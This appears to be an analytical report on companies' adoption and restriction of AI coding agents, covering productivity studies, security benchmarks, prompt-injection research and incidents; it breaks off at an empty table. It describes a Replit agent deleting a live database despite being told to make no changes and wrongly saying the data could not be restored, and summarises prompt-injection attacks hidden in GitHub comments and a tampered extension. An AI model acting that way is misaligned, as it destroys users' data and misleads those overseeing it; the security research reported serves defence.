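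The gain lasted for the whole four months, whereas an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Copilot CLI users had about twice the gain of Claude Code users, but different people used each tool. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticises comparisons of agents in public code for similarly mixing the effects of the model, the tool and the person. The researchers who ran the four-month study work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation. Even so, the study is good evidence that these engineers gained something from agents.

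### Faster coding, slower delivery?

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before customers can use the change. Suppose a change takes ten days from start to release, with three spent writing the code and seven on review, testing and waiting. An agent that halves the writing time cuts the total to eight and a half days, a saving of 15 percent. If developers then start more changes than their colleagues can review or the test systems can handle, the extra changes wait and the saving can disappear.

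*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of the testing company CircleCI, describes 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. On a typical day, there were 40 percent more runs on unmerged work than in the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering any faster. Tests were passing more often than early in the year, which suggests that flawed code was no longer the main obstacle. CircleCI sells a way to speed up testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

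Google's annual DORA surveys measure throughput, meaning how many changes a team releases and how quickly, and stability, meaning how seldom those releases fail. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that in 2024, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability. DORA (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. These are correlations among survey respondents, and teams with hurried release schedules may simply adopt more AI.

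DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to estimating the return on the tools and contains no new survey. It includes two costs that a count of finished code would miss. The "verification tax" is the time developers spend checking code that looks right but may not be, and the "instability tax" is the cost of more failed releases. In its example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 while the failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. Releases increase by 12 percent and failures by 34 percent, and the additional failures cost $344,000 a year in downtime.

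In the same example, 500 technical staff save about an eighth of their time, and the first-year return is 39 percent. DORA calls such estimates highly uncertain, and this one depends heavily on the price of the tools. The example includes only $330 per person per year for licences and usage. With an agent that costs $500 a month, the return falls to about 4 percent.

DORA also expects productivity to drop at first while people learn the tools, by 15 percent for three months in its example. It warns that executives often mistake this drop for failure and withdraw funding. Some companies that give up the tools within a few months may be making this mistake, even if they cite security.

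### Pressures that don't depend on measured gains

Developers' preferences are probably the best documented of the other pressures. METR could not find enough people willing to work without AI, and Microsoft could not get its control group to wait for access. This demand would probably persist even if productivity gains were small, since the developers in METR's first trial liked the tools even though the tools were slowing them down. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) provides further evidence. In an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, yet other surveys found agent use rising steeply over much the same period.

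The preference was weaker for the older tools. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, 30 to 40 percent of developers never tried Copilot. But a company that bans agents now has to consider whether developers might leave. DORA estimates that replacing a developer costs one and a half to two times their salary, or $264,000 to $352,000 with the staff costs in its example.

Colleagues and managers matter too. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI in a given week were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. The odds were 82 percent higher if the engineer's direct manager had recently used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell how much of this is due to imitation, instructions from managers, or similar people working together. If it is largely imitation, it resembles the effect measured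 by q, the imitation coefficient in the Bass model, and a ban in one department would slow adoption in neighboring departments.

Executives at some companies have pushed adoption more openly. Amazon ranked employees by token use, and Meta had a similar dashboard, on which the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an estimate that this could have cost more than $1.4 million. Uber used up its AI budget in four months, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*. Such mandates probably wouldn't last long if the gains were small, because finance departments would eventually question the spending.

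Evidence that competition drives adoption is mostly indirect. DORA's report cites a Google Cloud finding that 88 percent of early adopters of AI agents already see a positive return. Google sells such agents, but an executive who reads the figure may still worry that rivals are pulling ahead. Because this worry depends on what rivals appear to gain, it could persist for a year or two after careful studies had found little benefit. It would fade faster if well-known competitors cut back their use of the tools.

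Tight staff budgets could also lead companies to adopt the tools, though there is little evidence that they do. Accenture's layoffs during a Copilot trial show only that job cuts and AI rollouts can coincide. DORA's example is better evidence of how companies justify the purchase, since about $11 million of its $11.6 million in first-year value is the cost of developers the company does not have to hire. A company that has frozen hiring on that assumption would find it expensive to withdraw the tools. If the gains turned out to be small, however, work would pile up and the company would have to hire anyway, which would weaken this pressure.

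When a coding tool comes bundled with a larger contract, a company saves almost nothing by dropping it. A company's existing ties can also decide which tool its developers use. Microsoft is an extreme case because it owns GitHub. In spring 2026 it told most of its engineers that their Claude Code licences would end in about a month and that they should use Copilot CLI instead. Bundles would keep the number of licences up even if productivity gains were negligible, but they do less to keep up how much each developer uses the tool now that suppliers increasingly charge by the token.

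### A break-even calculation

A tool has to save a fairly small amount of time to justify its price. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and a tool costs $500 a month, it has to save five hours, or about 3 percent of a 160-hour month. A developer who spends half the month on coding tasks needs to do them about 6 percent faster. At METR's estimated speedups, newcomers (4 percent) would save 3.2 hours, less than the five needed, and returning developers (18 percent) would save 14.4 hours. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true saving could be above or below five hours.

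Suppose the tool also creates a 1 percent chance each year of a security incident that costs the company $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. Spread over 500 developers, that is about $8 a month each, or the cost of five minutes of work. The table compares this risk with two worse ones.

| Yearly chance | Size of loss | Expected loss per year | Per developer per month |
|---|---|---|---|
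| 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $8 |
| 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | $83 |
| 0.1% | $500 million | $500,000 | $83 |

Even at $83 a month, the tool has to save only 50 more minutes to pay for itself. If it saves ten hours, the company gains $500 per developer per month after paying for the tool, or $3 million a year. The chance of a $5 million loss would have to reach 60 percent a year to cancel that gain. One developer who resigns over a ban costs at least five times as much as the 1 percent risk does in an average year. These figures don't show how often incidents actually happen, but a company that weighs average costs against average benefits will usually keep the tool across a wide range of plausible incident rates.

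The last two rows have the same average but could lead to opposite decisions. A company worth $300 million can absorb several $5 million losses, but a $500 million loss would bankrupt it. Its owners and lenders may reasonably refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss, even if the average is favourable. The chief information security officer has reason to be even more cautious, because they get no credit for the hours saved and may lose their job over a far smaller incident.

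A regulator's demand differs in that its cost is certain once it arrives. If a bank's supervisor required extra human checks on AI-written code that took six hours per developer per month, the $600 cost would exceed the $500 gain. If the bank's licence depended on withdrawing the tool, no realistic number of saved hours would justify keeping it. But most demands and most catastrophic risks concern only some of a company's systems. If the bank withdrew agents from the 50 developers who work on its payment system and kept them for the other 450, it would lose $300,000 of its $3 million yearly gain and might remove most of the danger.

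## Security tests and incidents

Whether the security risk of AI coding tools outweighs the hours they save depends on how often they cause serious harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Researchers have instead measured how often the tools write flawed code and how often attackers can hijack them, and both rates are high in some tests. Well-documented incidents are much rarer, and the two best known from 2025 did little lasting damage.

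### How often AI tools write flawed code

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of GitHub's Copilot in situations prone to the most dangerous kinds of software weakness. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs Copilot generated were flawed, but the study did not test human programmers on the same tasks. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not, among 47 students and professionals working in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

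Other experiments with people have not repeated that result. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build a small website with user registration and login. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. The researchers checked the working submissions for five weaknesses. Developers without AI avoided 1.8 of the five on average, compared with 2.1 for the free version and 2.3 for the paid one, but these differences could be due to chance. The paper also describes a trial in which students with AI produced at most 10 percent more security bugs, and another in which Copilot users wrote more secure code on the harder task.

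Although Jost and colleagues had asked everyone to pay attention to security, about 40 percent of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 percent of those using Gemini. Nearly everyone in all three groups left the site open to requests sent by other websites in a user's name. A company that worries about AI-written code should compare it with what its own staff would have written without AI, which may be less secure than the company assumes.

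*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared code on a much larger scale, using 787,562 pairs of functions (short, named blocks of code). Each pair had a human version from an open-source project and a version that an AI model wrote from its description. In Python and Java, automated scanners flagged more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand and often get it wrong, the scanners flagged a larger number of severe problems in the human versions. A scanner's warning doesn't prove that a flaw can be exploited. Most of the models were old, but the researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer one, on 600 tasks selected for being prone to problems, and the scanners flagged security issues in about a third of its answers.

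In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with six recent models. They made 450 tasks from 150 known vulnerabilities by removing the flawed code at three scales: a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. The agents had to write the missing code from instructions that described what it should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original weakness still succeeded. Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90 percent of the tasks, but the best of them, with Claude Fable 5, wrote working code that also withstood the attack for only 25.1 percent.

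That figure does not mean that agents write worse code than people, because every task comes from a place where the original developers had made the mistake, so their code would also have scored zero. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases when choosing from the public vulnerabilities. Alibaba's Qwen team helped write the benchmark and used its own model to draft the tests, but that model ranked in the middle.

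A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised the share of working, secure answers from 24.7 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and by about 16 percentage points for two other models, although a fourth barely improved. Developers may not think to add such a reminder themselves, but a company can easily include it in an agent's standing instructions. *From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study that observed and interviewed 15 professional engineers, likewise concludes that assistants leave out security measures unless someone asks for them.

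The security company Veracode has repeated its test several times, so its results are the best evidence on whether newer models are improving. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56 percent, compared with 55 percent in the first report. Veracode sells code checking, so it benefits if models keep failing. The average might also hide some progress. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), also from Veracode, describes it as covering more than 100 models tracked since testing began, and an average that includes every old model would rise slowly even if the new ones were much better.

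Newer models do not seem to be much better, though. Veracode tested 11 of them in 2026. Six passed between 50 and 53 percent of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent. Even if the other four had matched GPT-5.5, the average for all 11 would have been just under 60 percent. According to Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models had already passed at least 70 percent of the tasks in an earlier round.

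*Broken by Default* (2026) reports similar failure rates for seven older or smaller models. The table shows how differently these tests define success.

| Test | What the models wrote | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1,689 programs with Copilot | About 40% flawed | None |
| *Broken by Default* | 500 answers from each of 7 models | 55.8% flawed on average | None |
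| Veracode | Answers to 80 tasks in the 2026 round | 44% flawed on average, 32% for the best model | None |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 pieces of code from each of 6 agents | 16.4% to 25.1% working and secure | The original code had the flaw every time |
| Jost and colleagues | A small website, with or without Gemini | 2.1 or 2.3 of 5 weaknesses avoided | 1.8 of 5 without AI |

Results also vary widely by type of flaw. In Veracode's test, models passed 83 percent of the tasks on SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a form field, but only 15 percent of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a program into a web page. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory errors but almost never withheld data from users who should not see it. Programmers can write safe database queries in a standard way, but deciding who may see which data requires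 knowing how people will use the program. Requests often omit that information, so better models alone may not solve this problem.

### From a flaw to a breach

The tests behind the 44 percent flaw rate consist almost entirely of tasks where a security mistake is easy to make, so the rate is not a forecast of how much AI-written software will suffer a breach. Much of a developer's work, such as changing the layout of a page, carries less risk of such mistakes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 files on GitHub attributed to AI tools. Even in Python, the language with the highest rate, only 12.1 percent of the files had a detectable weakness. Files and test tasks are different units, but the gap shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the measured rate.

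A flaw also has to get past review, reach a live system and be accessible to an attacker, who then has to find it before the company does. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 50 of which affect something sensitive such as a login page, and AI introduces a flaw in 40 of those 50. That is 80 percent of the sensitive changes but 4 percent of all changes. If reviewers catch 30 of the flaws, ten go live, and if outsiders can reach a fifth of those, attackers could find two of them.

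The number of flaws that go live can still rise quickly as developers use AI more. Suppose agents double the team's output to 2,000 changes, but reviewers still have time for only 1,000, chosen at random. There are now 80 flaws, and half of them are in changes that nobody reviews. The reviewers catch 30 of the other 40, as before, so 50 flaws go live instead of ten, even though the quality of the AI's code hasn't changed. This increase is a better reason for concern than the flaw rate, and it suggests that a worried company should first limit how fast agents' code goes live or add checks.

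### Hijacking the tools

An attacker who takes control of a coding agent can use whatever permissions its user has given it. The agent might read private code and stored passwords, send them to an outside address, or alter software the company later delivers to customers. Attackers can use prompt injection, or they can tamper with a code editor extension and reach every user through a routine update.

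These attacks have often worked in laboratory tests. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates from 41 to 84 percent for 314 attack texts against versions of Cursor and Copilot that are now more than a year old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public contest in which attackers succeeded in only 2.5 percent of their attempts in coding scenarios. Results varied widely between models, but even against the most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5, attackers triggered 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

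A 2.5 percent attack success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 28 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a good defence may stop the same trick every time and a skilled attacker learns from failure. Still, a company would be unwise to give an agent access to valuable passwords just because the average success rate is low.

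The success of an attack also depends on the program around the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports trials in which an agent had to run a project's tests and one of the test files contained an attack. With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 51 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in 12 percent in OpenCode, another coding agent. The rate was 13 percent in Claude Code, which used a different model. These figures are rough, since each comes from about 40 runs, but the gap between Codex and OpenCode is too large to be mostly chance. On another task, the rate in Codex was only 10 percent. A company alarmed by the 51 percent figure could greatly reduce its risk by changing tools, without giving up agents.

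For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million public problem reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for real attacks hidden in text that an agent receives but human readers can't see. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated checks. About one in five mentioned the targeted agent's actual tools or outputs, which suggests that the attacker had studied the project first.

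Nakibly and Babo then tried the 43 attacks on five models in a closed environment. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and the other four resisted. None of the attacks worked when the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text. This defence is simple, but it would not stop instructions in visible text. The search left out private code and the rest of the web, so the true number of attacks is probably much higher than 43.

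Projects used most of the hidden text to coordinate their own agents, noting which agent had claimed a task or what it should do next. This use grew fivefold in four months, which suggests that some projects are relying more heavily on agents. It also gives attackers a new way to attack these projects, because anyone who can comment can forge such a note.

### Errors, attacks, supplier conduct and overreach

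A company would respond differently to the various incidents in the news that are often grouped together as AI failures. The most ordinary kind is an error in code that someone then deploys. Jost and colleagues mention that after a recent outage, Amazon brought in senior engineers to deal with problems from AI-assisted changes. Such errors are hard to count because a company may not know, or may not disclose, which tool wrote the faulty code.

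In July 2025, an attacker exploited overly broad permissions in Amazon's publishing system to tamper with Amazon Q, the company's coding assistant. The attacker altered the assistant's extension for a popular code editor, adding an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon published the altered version without noticing. It later said that a mistake in the attacker's code had prevented the instruction from running and that no customer resources had been affected. Amazon cancelled the credentials involved, withdrew the version and issued a clean one. Customers escaped harm partly by luck, and reviewing AI-written code would not have protected them.

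In the same month, an agent from the app builder Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent also produced a message wrongly stating that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. No outsider was involved, and the agent's access permissions allowed the deletion despite Lemkin's instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent could only plan. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

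The September 2026 incident involving the coding tool ZCode concerned the conduct of its supplier, the Chinese AI company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). On September 18, a developer who writes as Ferstar reported that ZCode had packed one of his commercial projects into a 313-megabyte encrypted archive and tried to upload it. According to *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026), the upload failed 564 times and the archive never left his computer. A much smaller archive of a public project did reach the server. Another blogger reported at least three uploads.

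About a third of the large archive was the project's full change history. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, explains that such a history can contain passwords and abandoned work that are no longer in the current files. Ferstar could not open the archive because only Z.ai had the key. Z.ai traced the uploads to a feature, on by default, that generated documentation in the cloud. A company's ordinary defences against hackers might not have caught the uploads, because the approved tool was working as designed.

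Z.ai apologised the same day. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) that the company said it destroyed uploaded data as soon as it had generated the documentation. Z.ai then removed the feature and published ZCode's source code without its development history, so outsiders can't use the code to trace how the feature developed. Two outside organisations checked the cloud storage. One reported that it was empty, and the other that it no longer existed. Neither finding shows what data the storage had held before or whether anyone had copied that data. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered its security overhaul complete by September 24.

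### Did use fall afterwards?

There appear to be no public figures showing whether any of these incidents reduced use. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap*, reports that Z.ai has announced changes that might reassure customers, including a planned option to retain none of their data. The plan shows that Z.ai took the complaints seriously, but a supplier might offer such an option even if it had lost no customers.

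A sound comparison would need weekly or monthly figures for the affected tool and for similar tools without an incident. The figures should start several months before the incident, to show whether the tools were growing at the same rate, and continue until annual contracts come up for renewal. No supplier should have changed its prices or usage limits during that period. The comparison also has to account for customers who move between the tools.

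| Developers using it | Before the incident | Three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tool | 100,000 | 94,000 | −6% |
| Rival tools | 300,000 | 312,000 | +4% |
| All tools | 400,000 | 406,000 | +1.5% |

Comparing the affected tool with its rivals overstates its losses if some of its users switched to them. If the tool had grown by 4 percent like its rivals, it would have had 104,000 users, which suggests it lost 10,000 because of the incident. But suppose 6,000 of the rivals' new users came from the affected tool. Without them, the rivals would have grown by only 2 percent. At that rate, the affected tool would have reached 102,000 users, so it lost 8,000. Of these, 6,000 switched, and only the 2,000 who gave up AI coding tools, or half a percent of all users, reduced total adoption.

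Replit and ZCode would both be hard cases for this test, even with good figures. In the weeks before it lost Lemkin's data, Replit began charging by how much work its agent did. Its reported annual revenue rate rose from about $100 million in June 2025 to about $150 million in September, so the incident did not stop its growth, but those figures don't show how fast it would otherwise have grown. On the day it apologised, Z.ai gave all ZCode users an extra reset of their weekly usage limit. This free use could have kept token counts up even as customers left.

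The 2025 incidents could have delayed some adoption at the companies that Cyberhaven monitors, but they did not cause a lasting fall. The share of developers using coding assistants at these companies more than doubled during 2025, rising by about 2.7 percentage points a month on average. If the July incidents had stopped all growth for a month, the December figure might have been 2.7 points lower as a result, and nobody could detect that from the January and December figures alone.

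### When attacks increase demand for AI

Security fears can also push companies towards AI tools. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that on November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. If attackers find and exploit flaws faster, companies have to repair them faster, and coding agents can help. Veracode cites the telecoms company Verizon's finding that 31 percent of breaches now begin with a software vulnerability, more than begin with stolen passwords.

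However, companies may not need AI to respond. The Centre also said that the attacks used familiar methods and that good security practice would have prevented almost all of them. A company with a backlog of known flaws could hire more engineers or apply existing updates sooner, although using an agent might be cheaper.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help defenders. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to an advanced model to find and fix flaws in important software. After the project began, outside researchers who had worked only on the code it covered reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities than researchers who had never worked on that code. This is consistent with the organisations fixing flaws before outsiders could find them.

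The effect was small in absolute terms, at about one fewer reported vulnerability every two years per researcher who had specialised in that code. The number of flaws these specialists reported had already been drifting down relative to other researchers during 2025, before the project began, so part of the fall may be a continuation of that trend. Some may have moved to other software because they expected the easy discoveries to be gone. Unlike the evidence on incidents, the study has a comparison group, but it measures reported flaws, not how many companies bought AI tools as a result.

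Concern about AI-written code may lead companies to use more AI. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 25.1 percent for the best single model. The researchers therefore suggest having a second model review the first one's work. A company that did so for every change would use more tokens per developer, even with the same number of users. A survey of its managers could show growing worry about AI while that worry was increasing the company's AI spending.

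## Companies that have restricted AI coding tools

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs took AI coding tools away from most of its traders and bankers, three months after its technology chief praised what such staff were building with them. ByteDance, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft have also restricted some of these tools since the spring. But most of these companies kept or offered another tool, and several had reasons other than security.

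### Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs has updated its internal guidance to reserve Claude Code and the tools of Microsoft's GitHub for its engineers, according to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), which draws on a November 2 Bloomberg report. "Strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept their access, but most other traders and bankers lost it. They had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading, model market moves and produce text and graphics, and the change frustrated some of them.

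In July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had told Bloomberg that traders and bankers were building tools with AI and passing them to engineers to improve. This meant the person who understood the problem could make a first version without waiting for an engineer. But Claude Code typically has the same access as the person using it, and traders handle client information on their computers. A trader could also start relying on a script the day it was written, without the review and testing that an engineer's code usually goes through before it reaches anything important.

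Goldman tries out AI tools in different departments and weighs factors such as productivity and risk management before deciding who should keep them, according to a spokesperson paraphrased in 凤凰网科技's *高盛收紧AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report. By that account, the traders had been part of a trial, but a company has an obvious reason to describe a tool it has just withdrawn as a trial. "Risk" at a bank can also mean a mispriced trade as well as a data leak. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, calls the justification thin and suspects that the real problem is a lack of rules and training.

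Cornelißen also writes that the affected teams have no internal replacement for now, while State of AI reports that Goldman's own AI assistant is still available across the firm. These accounts are compatible because the assistant, which handles documents, drafts and data analysis, can take over some of the traders' written work but can't replace an agent that builds and runs programs.

About 12,000 of Goldman's roughly 47,000 employees are developers. The number of other employees who had been using the tools is not public. If 3,000 had, and each used a tenth as many tokens as a developer, the bank would lose 20 percent of its users but only 2.4 percent of its token use. Its developers could make up for that by using 2.5 percent more tokens, so such a restriction would have very little effect on a supplier's revenue.

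Goldman has meanwhile expanded its use of Claude elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers spent six months at the bank helping build agents for trade accounting and taking on new clients, and Goldman's engineering teams run them. The bank seems less concerned about agents themselves than about their use by people who can't check the code. In an opinion article, *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, Harrison (2026) expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers. He may well be right, but Goldman is the only prominent case so far.

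### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, restricted which data outside AI tools can access rather than which employees can use them. *ByteDance reportedly tightens access to Claude and Codex* (Wu, 2026) describes rules that, from the start of November, block these tools from all "L4" code repositories and from L4 documents in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software. The block applies even to accounts that employees pay for themselves. Some uses within Seed, the team that develops ByteDance's AI models, are exempt. According to 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料* (2026), an insider said that employees could still use personal accounts in their private lives and for work information that is already public.

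L4 is more likely a label for sensitive material than a job grade, because Hong Dingkun, ByteDance's vice president of technology, told staff that a leak of "L3 and above content" would have very serious consequences. Wu takes it to be a grade that covers team leads and some junior managers. If it labels material instead, the rule depends on what a developer is working on, and even a junior developer assigned to a core system would lose outside tools there.

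Hong gave data security as the main reason. He denied that ByteDance was trying to promote its own products, saying that forcing people to use them works badly. The details mostly support him. Cost can't explain a block on accounts that employees buy with their own money. 快科技's *字节跳动被指限制员工使用外部AI 知情人士回应* (2026) mentions another possible motive, ByteDance's internal ban on distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). But if that were the motive, the company would have had the most reason to restrict Seed, where the training happens, and it gave Seed exemptions.

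In May 2025, ByteDance's security staff announced that the company would phase out Cursor, Windsurf and similar tools because of possible leaks, and named its own coding tool, Trae, as the replacement. The concern about leaks may be sincere, but ByteDance may also have had a commercial motive, since its developers now test and use Trae.

Wu expects the new rules to affect the daily work of thousands of technical employees once ByteDance has fully phased them in. Whether those developers will use less AI depends on how good the in-house tools are, and there are no public figures on that. If Trae is clearly worse than Claude Code, developers could use AI less on the code that matters most to ByteDance, even if they all still count as users.

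### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Alibaba's is the case closest to a full withdrawal. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company barred all staff from using Claude Code in the office from July 10, 2026, and put it on "a list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

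The concern was hidden code that security researchers had found in Claude Code, which could identify users in China or at Chinese AI labs. According to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), the code inspected a computer's time zone and proxy settings, which can show how its internet traffic is routed, then added subtle markers to prompts sent to Anthropic's servers. An Anthropic employee wrote that this was an experiment begun in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. He added that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been planning to remove the feature, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

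However, Alibaba and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known attempt to extract its models' capabilities by distillation. Before Alibaba's ban, Anthropic had also never allowed Chinese companies to use its models. Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees*, reports that Alibaba also told staff to remove Claude models from their work computers.

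Alibaba's developers could still code with AI, because the company told them to use its own coding platform, Qoder. This fits the report's definition of substitution. Developers who preferred Claude Code may do less with Qoder, but there are no figures on that either.

A Chinese government database of software flaws issued its own warning the following week. Chang (2026), in *Beyond Claude Code*, reports that it urged organisations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to repaired ones. Alibaba's ban was stricter than this advice, which a company could follow and still keep the tool. Chang also cites analysts who expect Chinese developers to move to domestic products such as Trae and Qoder, and a Beijing lawyer who expects more companies to abandon foreign AI tools, partly to promote national self-reliance. These predictions are about which suppliers companies will use. JetBrains'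 survey from around the same time found much heavier reliance on agents in East Asia than in Europe, so prominent bans can coexist with very heavy use.

### Contracts, rivals' outputs and dependence

Goldman had restricted Claude once before, for a different reason. In April 2026 its bankers in Hong Kong could no longer use Claude through the bank's internal AI platform, as the Financial Times first reported. According to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, the bank consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly, and concluded that staff in Hong Kong should not use any Anthropic product. In Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong.

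Goldman kept ChatGPT and Gemini available on the same platform, Private Banker International reported. It would presumably have removed them too if it had been worried about client data reaching AI companies in general. JPMorgan removed Claude from its approved tools in Hong Kong in June. Contract terms explain Goldman's decision and could easily explain JPMorgan's, though a tally of companies that have "banned Claude" would include both banks.

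Since May 2026, Meta has limited the use of Claude Code and Codex by engineers in its AI department, according to CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026). Meta worried that these engineers might let a rival's outputs into the data that trains its own models, which could breach the rival's terms of use and lead to a legal dispute. It told some teams to immediately stop high-risk tasks that relied on the two tools. CBINEWS describes the decision as unrelated to cost or productivity. The headline announces a strict ban for Meta's engineers, but the report describes limits in only one department.

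Months after that limit, Meta and Microsoft were still among Anthropic's biggest corporate customers, but both were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) attributes this to a wish to rely less on other companies' AI. Cost may also have contributed, since Microsoft's executives had been projecting how much the company would spend on Claude. Microsoft had already told most of its engineers in the spring to move from Claude Code to its own Copilot CLI.

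### How billing by use created a reason to ration

When GitHub started selling Copilot for $10 a month, a company could work out its bill by counting developers. Under usage-based billing, the bill depends on how each developer works, and a developer who uses agents can cost many times as much as one who uses an assistant.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task. At each step, the model rereads the task's record, which starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, and writes 500 tokens. In total, it reads 2.36 million tokens and writes 20,000. At €4 per million tokens read and €20 per million written, around the middle of the range eu-LISA gives for Claude Code, the task costs €9.84. A developer who assigns the agent three such tasks a day for 20 days would spend about €590.

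Some suppliers charge much less for text the model has just read. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the monthly bill falls to about €100. A colleague who asks a coding assistant ten short questions a day, each with 4,000 tokens to read and 500 to write, costs about €5 a month. That is still a twentyfold difference, which the company would not have seen under a fixed fee.

Companies can respond with a monthly spending cap, a cheaper default model, or a rule that heavy users need a manager's approval. A cap of €50 would stop the agent user halfway through the month and never affect the colleague. It would reduce how much heavy users use the tools, but not how many people use them. The cap also becomes less restrictive as prices fall. At half the price, €50 would cover the agent user's whole month.

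State of AI had reported by early November that Apple limits how much its employees can spend on AI. A finance department might want such a limit to avoid what happened at Uber, which used up its AI budget in four months. ByteDance's block is a security rule that applies to L4 code however many tokens a developer uses, and cheaper tokens would not relax it. When a company's public explanation for a restriction is vague, checking whether the restriction depends on spending often helps in working out why the company acted.

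It is unclear whether Goldman took agents away from its bankers because of cost or security, since doing so reduces both usage-based bills and risk. Goldman could have dealt with cost alone by giving the bankers a small budget, or with security alone by letting them use agents in a sealed-off environment. It did neither, so it may have decided that the benefit was too small to justify the trouble.

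### What became of the 2023 bans

Several large banks, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, three months after its release. That May, Samsung banned generative AI tools from company devices after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. Apple limited some employees' use of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot the same month because it feared leaks of confidential data.

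| Company | Restricted in 2023 | What followed | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
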